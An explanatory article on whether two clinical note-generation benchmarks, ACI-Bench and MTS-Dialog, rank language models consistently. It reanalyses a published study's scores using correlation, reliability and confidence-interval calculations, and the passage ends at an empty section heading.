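# Do benchmarks for the same task measure the same abilities? The case of clinical note generation

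## Note generation, benchmarks and measures of agreement

Clinical note generation is the task of turning a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a written note for the patient's medical record. Doctors have long typed these notes, dictated them, or left them to a scribe, an assistant who listens to the visit and writes it up. *Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes this work as among the most arduous and time-consuming that physicians do, and adds that scribes are costly, take time to train and often leave. These problems have led to interest in using language models, programs that write text in reply to instructions. The software records the visit, the model drafts a note, and the doctor checks it.

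People choosing a model to write clinical notes usually compare candidates on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with instructions and a scoring rule. In a note benchmark, models write notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the notes are graded. Several such benchmarks exist, and since they nominally test the same task, one would expect them to rank models in roughly the same order. To check whether they do, it helps to know first what goes into a note and what goes into a benchmark.

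### From conversation to note

Many clinicians write notes in the SOAP format, which the physician Larry Weed devised about half a century ago. The letters stand for its four headings. According to StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, Subjective covers what the patient reports, and Objective covers what the clinician measures or observes, such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Assessment gives the diagnosis, or the possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Plan lists the tests, medicines, referrals and advice that follow.

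In an invented visit, a man tells his doctor that his stomach has hurt for two weeks, then corrects this to three because the pain began before his daughter's birthday. They talk about the party. He says the pain burns and comes on when he has not eaten. When the doctor asks about medicines, he mentions taking supermarket ibuprofen for a bad knee, first saying two tablets a day, then four lately. His stools have not turned black. The doctor presses on his upper belly, which hurts, and says aloud that the rest is soft. She thinks the tablets are irritating his stomach. She tells him to stop them, suggests acetaminophen for the knee, and prescribes omeprazole, 20 mg before breakfast for four weeks. As he is leaving, the man adds that his father once had an ulcer.

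| Heading | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| Subjective | 52-year-old man with 3 weeks of burning epigastric pain, worse when fasting. Ibuprofen for knee pain, up to 4 tablets daily. Denies melena. Father had an ulcer. |
| Objective | Epigastric tenderness to palpation. Abdomen otherwise soft. |
| Assessment | Suspected NSAID gastritis. |
| Plan | Stop ibuprofen; acetaminophen for knee pain. Omeprazole 20 mg orally before breakfast for 4 weeks. |

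Writing this note takes several skills. The writer has to select the facts that matter and leave out the party. The patient corrected himself twice, so the note must also leave out "two weeks" and "two tablets". The ulcer came up last in the conversation but belongs under the first heading. The writer has to change "black stools" to "melena" and record ibuprofen as an NSAID, a class of painkillers. Pain appears twice because the patient's complaint is a symptom, while the tenderness the doctor finds on examination is a sign; StatPearls lists confusing the two as a common mistake. Nobody mentioned the man's age. A doctor would take it from the medical record, but a model that has only the conversation must either omit it or make it up.

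Yim and colleagues had annotators link each sentence of a note to the transcript sentences it drew on, for 163 real family-medicine visits and 20 visits from ACI-Bench, the role-played and scripted collection that their paper introduced. The notes drew on only 34% of the transcript sentences in the real visits, compared with 49% in ACI-Bench. In the real visits, 67% of the links crossed, meaning that the note gave the content in a different order from the conversation, compared with 75% in ACI-Bench. Linked passages also shared few words, scoring 0.15 in the real visits and 0.12 in ACI-Bench on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical vocabulary).

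A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. One model might catch every symptom but write twice as much as any doctor would read, while another might write a concise half-page that omits the father's ulcer. Which one scores higher depends on how the benchmark works.

### The parts of a benchmark

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Benchmarks for clinical notes can usefully be divided further into inputs, reference answers, prompt, metric and way of averaging.

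The inputs are conversations, which may cover all or part of a visit. The transcript may come from a human typist or from speech recognition, which can turn "hydronephrosis" into "high flow nephrosis". The reference answers are notes that the benchmark's makers supply as examples of a good result. Clinical notes have no universal standard layout, so a generated note can lose marks for putting the right facts under headings that the reference note does not have.

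The prompt is the instruction given to the model. Yim and colleagues used a single prompt for the OpenAI models they tested: "summarize the conversation to generate a clinical note with four sections", followed by the names of the sections. It contained no sample note and no guidance on length.

A metric is a rule that turns a model's output into a number. The ROUGE family of metrics counts the words and word sequences that a generated note shares with the reference note. Another metric, medcon, extracts the medical concepts from both notes and measures how much they overlap. On full notes in ACI-Bench, these metrics ranked the models differently. BART, a small model with extra training on ACI-Bench's own notes, led on single-word overlap with 53.5 against 51.8 for GPT-4, while GPT-4 led on medical concepts with 57.8 against 48.2. Copying out the entire transcript scored 55.7 on medical concepts,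 nearly as high as GPT-4, although it involves no selecting or ordering of information.

The way metrics are averaged can change which system ranks first. When Yim and colleagues graded notes section by section, they combined three ROUGE scores into one, then averaged that figure with medcon and two other metrics, so word overlap counted for a quarter of the total. On the assessment and plan, OpenAI's Text-davinci-003 came first with 46.2. A retrieval system, which copies the note of the training patient with the most similar conversation, scored 42.9. If all six scores are weighted equally, word overlap counts for half of the total and the retrieval system leads by a negligible margin, 39.3 to 39.2. Changing only the weights therefore makes a system that returns another patient's treatment plan score about as well as Text-davinci-003.

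Two benchmarks for the same task may differ in all of these parts. For instance, ACI-Bench uses whole visits of about 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while MTS-Dialog, another public note benchmark, uses snippets of about 140. Note-generation benchmarks are certain to share only the basic task of turning a conversation into clinical prose.

### Measuring agreement between benchmarks

To measure how much two benchmarks agree, researchers run the same models on both and calculate a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and -1 means complete reversal. Three coefficients are common, and they can give very different values for the same data.

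Pearson's coefficient, r, is calculated from the scores themselves. For each model, the difference between its score and the average is found on each benchmark, and the two differences are multiplied. r is the sum of these products, scaled by the spread of the scores on both benchmarks. It equals 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line.

Spearman's coefficient, rho, ignores the size of the gaps. It is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. When there are no ties it simplifies to

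rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish as follows.

| Model | Rank on first benchmark | Rank on second benchmark | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

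Kendall's coefficient, tau, compares the models two at a time. Five models make ten pairs. Eight of the pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks, while A and B swap places, as do D and E. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which here is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For two of these models picked at random, the chance that both benchmarks rank the same one higher is (1 + tau)/2, or 80%.

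The same two rankings give a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6, so a tau of 0.6 in one study is not evidence of weaker agreement than a rho of 0.8 in another. The benchmarks in the example also disagree about which model is best, which may be all a buyer wants to know.

A single outlier can inflate Pearson's coefficient. If five models score 62, 61, 60, 59 and 20 on one benchmark and, in the same order, 59, 60, 61, 62 and 20 on another, Pearson's r is 0.99, even though the benchmarks rank the top four models in opposite orders. The very weak model produces nearly all of the apparent agreement. Rho is 0 and tau is −0.2. For questions about rankings, rho and tau are safer, and Desai and colleagues use rho throughout. None of the three has a threshold for a "high" correlation that all fields accept.

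### Three kinds of validity

A committee of the American Psychological Association coined the term construct validity in the early 1950s, while trying to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of the idea. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that nobody can observe directly but that testers assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. The paper gives the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure either anxiety or academic ambition, so more evidence is needed. A correlation with other people's ratings of how tense the students are supports anxiety,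 and the lack of any correlation with career aims counts against ambition. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI, with the model in place of the person, the capability in place of the construct, and the benchmark in place of the test. The claim that researchers draw from the benchmark score then needs validating.

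Convergent validity is evidence that tests of the same ability give similar results. Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the idea in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and insisted that the tests should differ in method as much as possible. Agreement between nearly identical tests shows only that the measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different tests is harder to explain unless both measure the same attribute. If two note benchmarks with separate conversations, reference-note writers and metrics agreed, that would be strong evidence that they measure the same ability.

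Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different abilities agree less than tests of the same one. A test can lack it by correlating too highly with tests of other abilities. Campbell and Fiske cite the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, three of whose subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness. These results gave little reason to believe in social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske also warn about what is now known as a method effect, which is agreement that comes from a shared format rather than a shared ability. In a 1937 experiment on rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. If a note benchmark agrees with a medical multiple-choice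 exam as closely as it agrees with another note benchmark, a high correlation between the two note benchmarks is not evidence that they measure note writing in particular.

### Why a low correlation is ambiguous

Alaa and colleagues observe that models rank differently on medical benchmarks that supposedly evaluate the same task, and they take this as a reason to question the benchmarks' construct validity. However, one correlation cannot show what the problem is. As Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, when two tests of one construct do not correlate as expected, either test may be flawed, or the assumption that a single construct exists may be wrong.

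Two benchmarks may disagree because one of them is bad. For example, its metric might give high marks to a copied transcript, while a better benchmark would not. Both could also be bad in different ways.

Both benchmarks may also be sound but measure different things. Campbell and Fiske allow that a supposed trait may not be a single trait, and Desai and colleagues raise the same possibility for AI, where two benchmarks may be based on different but legitimate conceptions of an ability. For example, condensing an hour-long visit and rewording six lines about a sore knee are both note generation, but a clinic could reasonably care about only one of them. A second attribute may even raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on the other, as Cronbach and Meehl describe for some tests. A habit of writing long notes would do this if one metric counted recovered facts and the other penalised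 extra words.

The scores may also be noisy. With a few dozen conversations, models of similar quality can change rank by chance, and two noisy rankings cannot agree closely even if both benchmarks measure the same ability. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for every correlation to be judged against the reliability of both tests, the share of the differences between scores that is real and would recur on new items. They add that a narrow sample also lowers correlations. For example, two benchmarks may rank five excellent models in different orders even though both would easily separate them from a poor one.

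Finally, the models may have been prepared differently for the benchmark. The BART model that led on word overlap in ACI-Bench was trained on 67 of that benchmark's visits. Yim and colleagues attribute its lead to what it learned from those visits, including the exact section headings and the stock phrasing of examination results. GPT-4 had only the one-sentence prompt. On a benchmark with different headings, BART's advantage could disappear, which would lower the correlation between the two benchmarks even if both graded notes well. Recalculating the correlation using only models with the same preparation would test this, though in most studies that leaves very few models.

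## The study that compared ACI-Bench with MTS-Dialog

In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) ran the same language models on ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog, without further training on either, and concluded that the two benchmarks measure different things. The work came out of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in February 2025, and they presented it at a computational linguistics conference in Albuquerque that April. The comparison takes up only a few sentences of the paper, which is mostly about how multiple-choice exams of medical knowledge relate to tests in which a model writes free text.

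### Models, tasks and metrics

The study used up to 12 open models, which anyone can download and run. Three had extra training on medical material (BioMistral-MedMNX, JSL-MedLlama and Llama3-Med42), and the rest were general-purpose models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Qwen and Yi families. Most were small even for 2024, and all are far weaker than the models a clinic could buy at the end of 2026.

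Four of the tasks had a single correct answer per item: multiple-choice questions, prescriptions, text classification and relation extraction. Another six tasks, covering nine datasets, asked for free text. Only two of these six had more than one dataset. Clinical note-taking had ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog, and open-ended medical questions had three datasets, including CareQA-Open, which Arias-Duart and colleagues made by rewording questions from Spanish healthcare exams. The study could therefore compare only four pairs of benchmarks for the same free-text task, and only one of those pairs was for note-taking.

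The free-text tasks shared eleven metrics in four families. Among them, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU measure word overlap between the output and a reference text. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore use neural networks to estimate how close the two texts are in meaning. Prometheus, an LLM built for grading, scores each output against written criteria.

The last family, perplexity, does not require the model to write anything. The software feeds it the reference text and records how probable the model finds each successive piece. If the model gives the whole text a probability P, and the text is B bytes long, then

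bits per byte = −log₂(P) / B.

A lower number of bits per byte means that the model assigned the reference a higher probability. Byte perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this number, and word perplexity is the same quantity per word. BioMistral-MedMNX, for example, has 0.601 bits per byte on ACI-Bench, which gives the byte perplexity in the paper, 2^0.601 = 1.517. The open-source testing software lm-evaluation-harness hosts the study's tasks, and its *Scoring and Metrics* documentation accordingly lists these metrics under log-likelihood tasks, not generation tasks.

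Arias-Duart and colleagues tested all the models without a chat template, the layout of special markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Chat models are trained on conversations in this layout, and without it a model may treat the prompt as a text to be continued. The researchers had noticed that the template improved results on free-text tasks but lowered them on multiple-choice questions, so they left it out of both to keep them comparable. This was reasonable for the paper's main question, but it means that the models wrote their notes under conditions the researchers knew to be unfavourable.

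### The reported results

For the main comparison, the study averaged each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice exams and correlated that average with its scores on everything else. Among the smaller models, note-taking was the only task that correlated positively with the exams, and only weakly. Summarisation and question entailment correlated negatively. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that those tasks need little medical knowledge because the information is already in the input. This does not explain the difference, because in note-taking the conversation also supplies nearly all the facts.

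The second result is that the eleven metrics fell into three clusters when the benchmark was held fixed. The perplexity metrics formed one cluster and correlated above 0.96 with one another on every benchmark, as expected, since they are the same measurement on three scales. The word-overlap and meaning-based metrics formed the second cluster, and Prometheus was the only metric in the third.

Prometheus was also among the least stable metrics. Its scores changed the most when Arias-Duart and colleagues had another model reword the outputs without changing their meaning. They attributed this to Prometheus's sensitivity to punctuation and formatting. When they generated eleven answers to each CareQA-Open question, Prometheus and BLEURT scores varied the most across the answers.

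To compare benchmarks, the researchers took one metric at a time and correlated the models' scores on every pair of free-text benchmarks. They used eleven models, leaving out the largest, Llama-3.1-70B. They found that "no consistently high correlation is observed for any benchmark or task". They infer that each benchmark measures distinct aspects of performance, even when two benchmarks share a task, as ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog do. In their view, this shows the importance of a benchmark's source, meaning who made it and in what context. They recommend specialised evaluations for each use because results on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

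Because of the word "consistently", this claim can hold even if the correlation is high on some metrics, as long as it is low on others. The paper does not name the correlation coefficient it used or give a threshold for a high correlation.

### Agreement recalculated from the published scores

The paper's appendix lists every model's score on every benchmark, so anyone can recalculate the agreement. The table below shows this calculation for ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog, using the same eleven models.

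| Metric | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Word perplexity | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Bits per byte | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| BLEURT | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Prometheus | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| MoverScore | 0.07 | −0.11 |

None of these is high by most standards, so the published scores support the paper's claim. But they range widely, from moderate agreement between the two benchmarks by word perplexity to no agreement by Prometheus. Someone who saw only the Prometheus row would draw a much more dramatic conclusion than someone who saw only the top half of the table.

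The Prometheus scores, which run from 0 to 1, show where the disagreement comes from.

| Model | MTS-Dialog | Rank | ACI-Bench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 0.459 | 1 | 0.263 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.417 | 2 | 0.138 | 6= |
| Mistral-7B | 0.384 | 3 | 0.050 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.361 | 4 | 0.075 | 10 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.347 | 5 | 0.287 | 1 |
| BioMistral-MedMNX | 0.342 | 6 | 0.225 | 3 |
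| Phi-3-mini | 0.328 | 7 | 0.125 | 8= |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.281 | 8 | 0.175 | 5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.267 | 9 | 0.125 | 8= |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 0.241 | 10 | 0.138 | 6= |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.229 | 11 | 0.188 | 4 |

Mistral-7B is third on MTS-Dialog and last on ACI-Bench, while Llama-3.1-8B is last on MTS-Dialog and fourth on ACI-Bench. The two benchmarks rank 26 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and 27 in opposite orders, with two ties, which is about as much agreement as two random rankings would have.

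With so few models, removing one can change the result. Pearson's r drops from 0.12 to −0.19 without JSL-MedLlama, which does well on both benchmarks, and rises to 0.28 without Mistral-7B. The ACI-Bench scores also look imprecise. Their printed margins are mostly around 0.06, compared with less than 0.01 for MTS-Dialog, so chance must explain part of the disagreement.

The likely reason is that the study graded very few ACI-Bench notes. The paper does not give the number, but every Prometheus score on ACI-Bench matches a rounded multiple of 1/80, as it would if 20 notes were scored in steps of 0.25. ACI-Bench has 207 visits, and setting aside the 67 for training and 120 for testing also leaves 20. *EvalSense* (2026), a framework for choosing evaluation methods, used all 120 test visits in its case study of ACI-Bench.

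The two benchmarks' rankings agree more when models are scored by bits per byte. Of the pairs of models, 39 are in the same order on both benchmarks, 15 are in opposite orders, and one is tied. The main exception is Phi-3-medium, which ranks first on MTS-Dialog and eighth on ACI-Bench. Word perplexity gives almost the same ranking, but Pearson's r between the benchmarks is noticeably higher, only because word perplexity widens the gaps between the weakest models.

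The BERTScore figure deserves less weight than its place in the table suggests, because the models' scores on MTS-Dialog are so close that their ranking depends on the third decimal place. All eleven models score between 0.797 and 0.806, and five share a score of 0.800.

By the Prometheus scores in the same tables, ACI-Bench agrees more with some benchmarks for other tasks than with MTS-Dialog, the only other benchmark for its own task. Its rho is 0.00 with MTS-Dialog, but 0.63 with MEDIQA2019 and 0.53 with CareQA-Open, both sets of medical questions, and 0.54 with MedText, which asks for diagnoses and treatment recommendations. This counts against a common note-writing ability, which would be easier to defend if benchmarks for different tasks agreed even less than the two note benchmarks do.

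Word perplexity shows a similar pattern, with higher correlations. The two note benchmarks have a rho of 0.61 with each other, but ACI-Bench has 0.80 with MIMIC-III, a summarisation benchmark, and MTS-Dialog has 0.94 with MedText. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the results lack discriminant validity as well as convergent validity. Eleven models are too few to be sure of any one of these figures, though the pattern appears under two very different metrics.

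### Signs that many outputs were not notes

These rankings reflect note-writing ability only if the models' outputs were at least attempts at notes, and the word-overlap scores on MTS-Dialog give reason to doubt that they were. ROUGE-1 lies between 0.039 and 0.063 for every model, including Llama-3.1-70B. Yim and colleagues report that the reference notes in MTS-Dialog average 48 tokens. If a generated note also had 48 words, a score of 0.04 would mean that it shared about two words with the reference, which is fewer than two notes about the same complaint would normally share by chance.

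Excessive length is another possible cause. ROUGE-1 is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of both texts. If a reference note has four words and the model writes 200, including all four, the score is 8/204, or 0.04, even though the output contains the whole answer. A model that writes the right note and then invents more conversation would therefore score lower, and leaving out the chat template makes this more likely.

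The wording of the task may have contributed. The public test software describes the *MTS-Dialog* task as open-ended question answering, so a model might have treated the transcript as a question and given the patient advice instead of writing a note. Whatever the cause, an MTS-Dialog ranking based on such outputs would mostly reflect which models happened to come closest to the expected format.

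The models did somewhat better on ACI-Bench, but their scores were still low. Mistral-7B had the lowest ROUGE-1, at 0.046, and Llama3-Med42 had the highest, at 0.285, little more than half of GPT-4's score in Yim and colleagues' tests. Prometheus normally uses five grades. If 0 is the lowest grade and 1 the highest, the best model on ACI-Bench averaged little more than one grade above the lowest.

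Some outputs also appear to have been missing. For seven of the 12 models, most of the ACI-Bench margins read "nan" ("not a number"). One explanation is that the software could not score certain outputs, perhaps because they were empty, and averaged the rest. Mistral-7B's results on MedText fit this explanation. It has the lowest Prometheus score of all 12 models there (0.055) but the highest BERTScore (0.870), with a wider margin than most of the others. We would expect this pattern if Prometheus gave empty answers the lowest grade while BERTScore skipped them. The paper does not discuss this, so it remains a guess, but it would mean that a model's scores on different metrics came from different sets of notes.

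Word perplexity, which needs no model output, shows the most agreement between the two benchmarks, as we would expect if faulty outputs were the whole problem. But ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which score only the model's output, show almost as much. Perplexity is also a poor substitute for a test of note-writing, because a model trained on a lot of clinical prose can assign high probability to a reference note and still leave out half the symptoms when it writes one. The perplexity results therefore suggest that the disagreement in Prometheus scores is partly due to the set-up, but they don't show how well two properly run note benchmarks would agree.

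Rerunning the same models with their chat templates would be a fairly easy way to find out. The scores would probably rise, given the improvement that Arias-Duart and colleagues noticed on free-text tasks. The ranking might also change if omitting the template lowers some models' scores more than others'.

### From weak agreement to the benchmark's source

The study found weak to moderate agreement between the two benchmarks for eleven models under one set-up. It did not test whether the benchmarks' different sources limited that agreement, so this explanation is an inference. Testing it would require two benchmarks that differ only in who wrote them. ACI-Bench also has much longer conversations than MTS-Dialog and expects a full note rather than part of one. Its reference notes are about ten times as long, and the study apparently graded far fewer of them. Any of these differences could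 reorder the models even if the same clinicians had written every conversation and note.

The two benchmarks are a poor example of different sources if "who crafted the benchmark" refers to the research team. Three of the four people who wrote the MTS-Dialog paper, Asma Ben Abacha, Wen-wai Yim and Thomas Lin, also wrote the ACI-Bench paper with three others. The context did differ, since the conversations and notes were produced in different ways, but the study cannot separate the effect of this from that of their length or layout.

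The paper's other same-task comparisons also complicate the explanation. Three separate teams made the three benchmarks of open-ended medical questions, one of which draws on Spanish exams. When scored with Prometheus, their rankings still correlate with one another, with a rho of 0.72 to 0.77. If a different source were enough to upset a ranking, these should have disagreed too. When scored with ROUGE-1, the same three pairs have a rho of anywhere from 0.05 to 0.77, so the study's general finding of no consistently high correlation stands. But how much the rankings agree depends at least as much on the metric as on who made the benchmark.

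The question benchmarks may agree partly because of a method effect. Mistral-7B ranks last on all three by Prometheus score, and also on MedText and ACI-Bench. A model that often returns nothing usable without its chat template would be at the bottom of every such ranking, and this alone would make the rankings look alike. The exception is MTS-Dialog, where Mistral-7B ranks third and every model's output barely resembled the reference.

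The metrics also disagree within a single benchmark, as they did in Yim and colleagues' tests. The rankings by Prometheus and ROUGE-1 have a rho of 0.42 on ACI-Bench and 0.33 on MTS-Dialog. Llama3-Med42 leads ACI-Bench on ROUGE-1, BERTScore and bits per byte, but ranks in the middle on Prometheus. Two metrics on one benchmark can disagree about as much as two benchmarks do under one metric, and a difference in source cannot explain the disagreement between metrics on the same benchmark.

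In their conclusion, Arias-Duart and colleagues refer more broadly to the significance of the benchmark's design. This fits their evidence better, since design can include length, layout and scoring as well as authorship. Their advice to test models on the task one has in mind holds whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If the benchmarks disagree because of the source of their data, a clinic needs conversations and notes from a setting like its own. If they disagree because of missing chat templates or a sample of only 20 notes, the existing benchmarks might agree much better once someone runs them properly.

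## How much disagreement chance alone can produce

Two benchmarks of the same ability can disagree by chance. Each contains few conversations, so its scores are uncertain. The correlation between the benchmarks would be uncertain even if the scores were exact, because it is calculated from a limited number of models. Both problems affect the Prometheus scores for ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.12. The margins that Arias-Duart and colleagues print beside the scores appear to be standard errors. If so, they can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement could be due to chance.

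### Noise from having few notes

A model's score on a note benchmark is the average of its scores on individual notes. The standard error is how much this average would typically change if the benchmark used different conversations of the same kind. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of notes, so halving it takes four times as many notes.

On ACI-Bench, Yi-1.5-34B came first with 0.287 (standard error 0.069) and Llama-3.1-8B came fourth with 0.188 (standard error 0.063). If the two errors are independent, the gap of 0.10 has a standard error of √(0.069² + 0.063²) = 0.09. The gap between first and fourth place is therefore hardly larger than the amount it would typically vary from one set of conversations to another.

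Reliability extends this comparison to all the models at once:

reliability = (variance between models − mean squared standard error) / variance between models

In symbols, R = (s² − e²)/s², where s² is the variance of the models' scores and e² is the average of their squared standard errors. The scores vary partly because the models differ and partly because of noise, and subtracting e² leaves the variance due to differences between the models. R is 1 if the scores are exact and 0 if noise accounts for all the variance.

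| Prometheus scores, 11 models | ACI-Bench | MTS-Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors | 0.029 to 0.084 | 0.007 to 0.009 |
| Variance between models | 0.00546 | 0.00530 |
| Mean squared standard error | 0.00366 | 0.00006 |
| Reliability | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The models are about equally spread out on both benchmarks, but on ACI-Bench two-thirds of the variance is noise.

Metrics also differ in reliability. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compare how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones with how much its scores fluctuate from one training step to the next. They found that benchmarks became more reliable when they switched to a metric with a higher ratio of separation to fluctuation, for example from accuracy to perplexity. Lower noise may be one reason ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog agree better on word perplexity than on Prometheus scores.

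Running a model again on the same conversation adds more noise, though apparently not much. Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, had 12 models write ten notes for each of 112 role-played ACI-Bench visits, with settings that make the output as repeatable as possible. Some models produced the same text every time and others never did, but the typical similarity between a model's repeated notes, as measured by BERTScore, was above 96 out of 100 for all 12. BERTScore is a blunt measure, since two notes that differ only in a drug's dose would also score high.

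### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in the scores pulls a correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one benchmark × reliability of the other)

or r_obs = r_true × √(R₁R₂). For the Prometheus scores, √(0.33 × 0.99) is 0.57. If the two benchmarks measured identical abilities, the expected correlation would therefore be only 0.57, which few people would call high. Dividing the observed 0.12 by 0.57 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.21.

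According to *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), this correction assumes that the noise averages to zero for every model, that the errors on the two benchmarks are independent, and that nothing shifts every model's score at once. Independence is plausible here because the benchmarks use different conversations. The other two assumptions are more doubtful. If a model often returns an empty note because it lacks its chat template, the fault will recur on new conversations, and the formula will count it as a real difference in ability.

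The models' scores probably also share some error, since all the models presumably wrote notes for the same visits. A confusing visit lowers every model's score, which widens each standard error but doesn't change the ranking, so the reliability of 0.33 may be too low. A better estimate would require the scores for individual notes, which the paper does not report. If half of the squared error were shared, the reliability would be 0.66, the expected correlation between benchmarks that measure identical abilities would be 0.81, and the corrected correlation would be 0.15.

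The calculation here uses Pearson's r because the formula is exact for it but only approximate for rank correlations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes this when applying the formula to Spearman's coefficient.

A more serious difficulty is that the reliability is itself an estimate, and when it is close to zero, a small error in it can greatly change the corrected correlation. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, separately for 100 classes of image. In 70 of the classes, Spearman's correction produced an impossible correlation, above 1 or below −1. They therefore propose correcting only if a significance test shows that both reliabilities are above zero. In their simulations with 20 units and low reliability, none of the corrections did better than the uncorrected correlation. With 500 units, their method more than halved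 the mean squared error.

The ACI-Bench scores fail this test. The variance between models is 1.49 times the mean squared standard error. Eleven equally good models with 20 notes each would produce a ratio at least that high about one time in seven, and the rule requires less than one in ten. Li and Ni would therefore leave the correlation at 0.12, and 0.21 is better read as an illustration of the formula than as an estimate. Failing the test also means that the scores are weak evidence that the eleven models differ at all, let alone that they rank differently than on MTS-Dialog.

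### Uncertainty from having few models

The usual confidence interval for a correlation relies on a transformation that makes its errors roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.12 and n = 11, z is 0.12 and its standard error is 0.35. Going 1.96 standard errors below and above z gives −0.57 and 0.81, which convert back to correlations of −0.52 and 0.67.

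This interval would exclude a correlation of 0.8 if the scores were exact. Because they are noisy, both ends have to be divided by 0.57, which widens the interval so that it runs from −0.91 to past 1. If the two benchmarks measured identical abilities, the expected correlation would be 0.57, and the observed 0.12 is only 1.5 standard errors below that. A result that low would occur about one time in fifteen. The same scores would also be unsurprising if the benchmarks had nothing in common, so they cannot distinguish strong agreement from none. This remains true if half of the noise on ACI-Bench was shared, because the interval would still reach 0.83.

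The other metrics have the same problem. For word perplexity, the correlation is 0.59, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.88 that does not account for noise in the scores.

These intervals also treat the eleven models as independent, but the models come from only five families. Three derive from Llama, three from Mistral, two from Phi, two from Yi and one from Qwen. Models in a family share training data and writing style, so a second Llama model adds less information than a model from a new developer would. If each family counted as a single model, n would be 5 and the interval around 0.12 would run from −0.85 to 0.91. The appropriate width lies between that and the width for eleven independent models, and resampling whole families is one way to estimate it.

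Even a high correlation is uncertain when it is based on few models. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the effects of changes in companies, compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on 33 real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, but the 95% interval extended down to 0.50. The transformation above would put the lower end at 0.73, so it can be too optimistic.

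### How many notes and models would settle the question

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and uses fifteen. With fifteen models, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none if the scores are precise.

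Telling weak agreement from strong takes more models. With 28 models and exact scores, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from −0.08 to 0.605, and the interval around 0.8 runs from 0.609 to 0.90. With fewer models, the intervals overlap. Requiring them not to overlap is a strict standard, and ten models are enough if a measured correlation of 0.3 only has to rule out a true correlation of 0.8.

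Noisy scores raise these numbers steeply, and grading more notes brings them down again. If a benchmark has K times as many notes, its reliability rises from R to

K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R),

a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. The table below applies it to the Prometheus scores, on the assumption that the study graded 20 ACI-Bench notes per model. The last column gives the number of models that would keep the intervals for true correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 apart, after noise has shrunk both.

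| ACI-Bench notes graded | Reliability | Expected correlation if abilities are identical | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 150 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | about 90 |
| 120 (the test visits) | 0.75 | 0.86 | about 50 |
| 207 (all visits) | 0.84 | 0.91 | about 40 |
| Exact scores on both benchmarks | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Grading all 120 test visits would cut the number of models needed by two-thirds. This is much easier than finding another hundred models, particularly since many of them would be closely related to models already in the study. But reaching a reliability of 0.9 with these models and this judge would take about 365 notes, more than the whole of ACI-Bench can provide.

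### Closely matched models and saturated benchmarks

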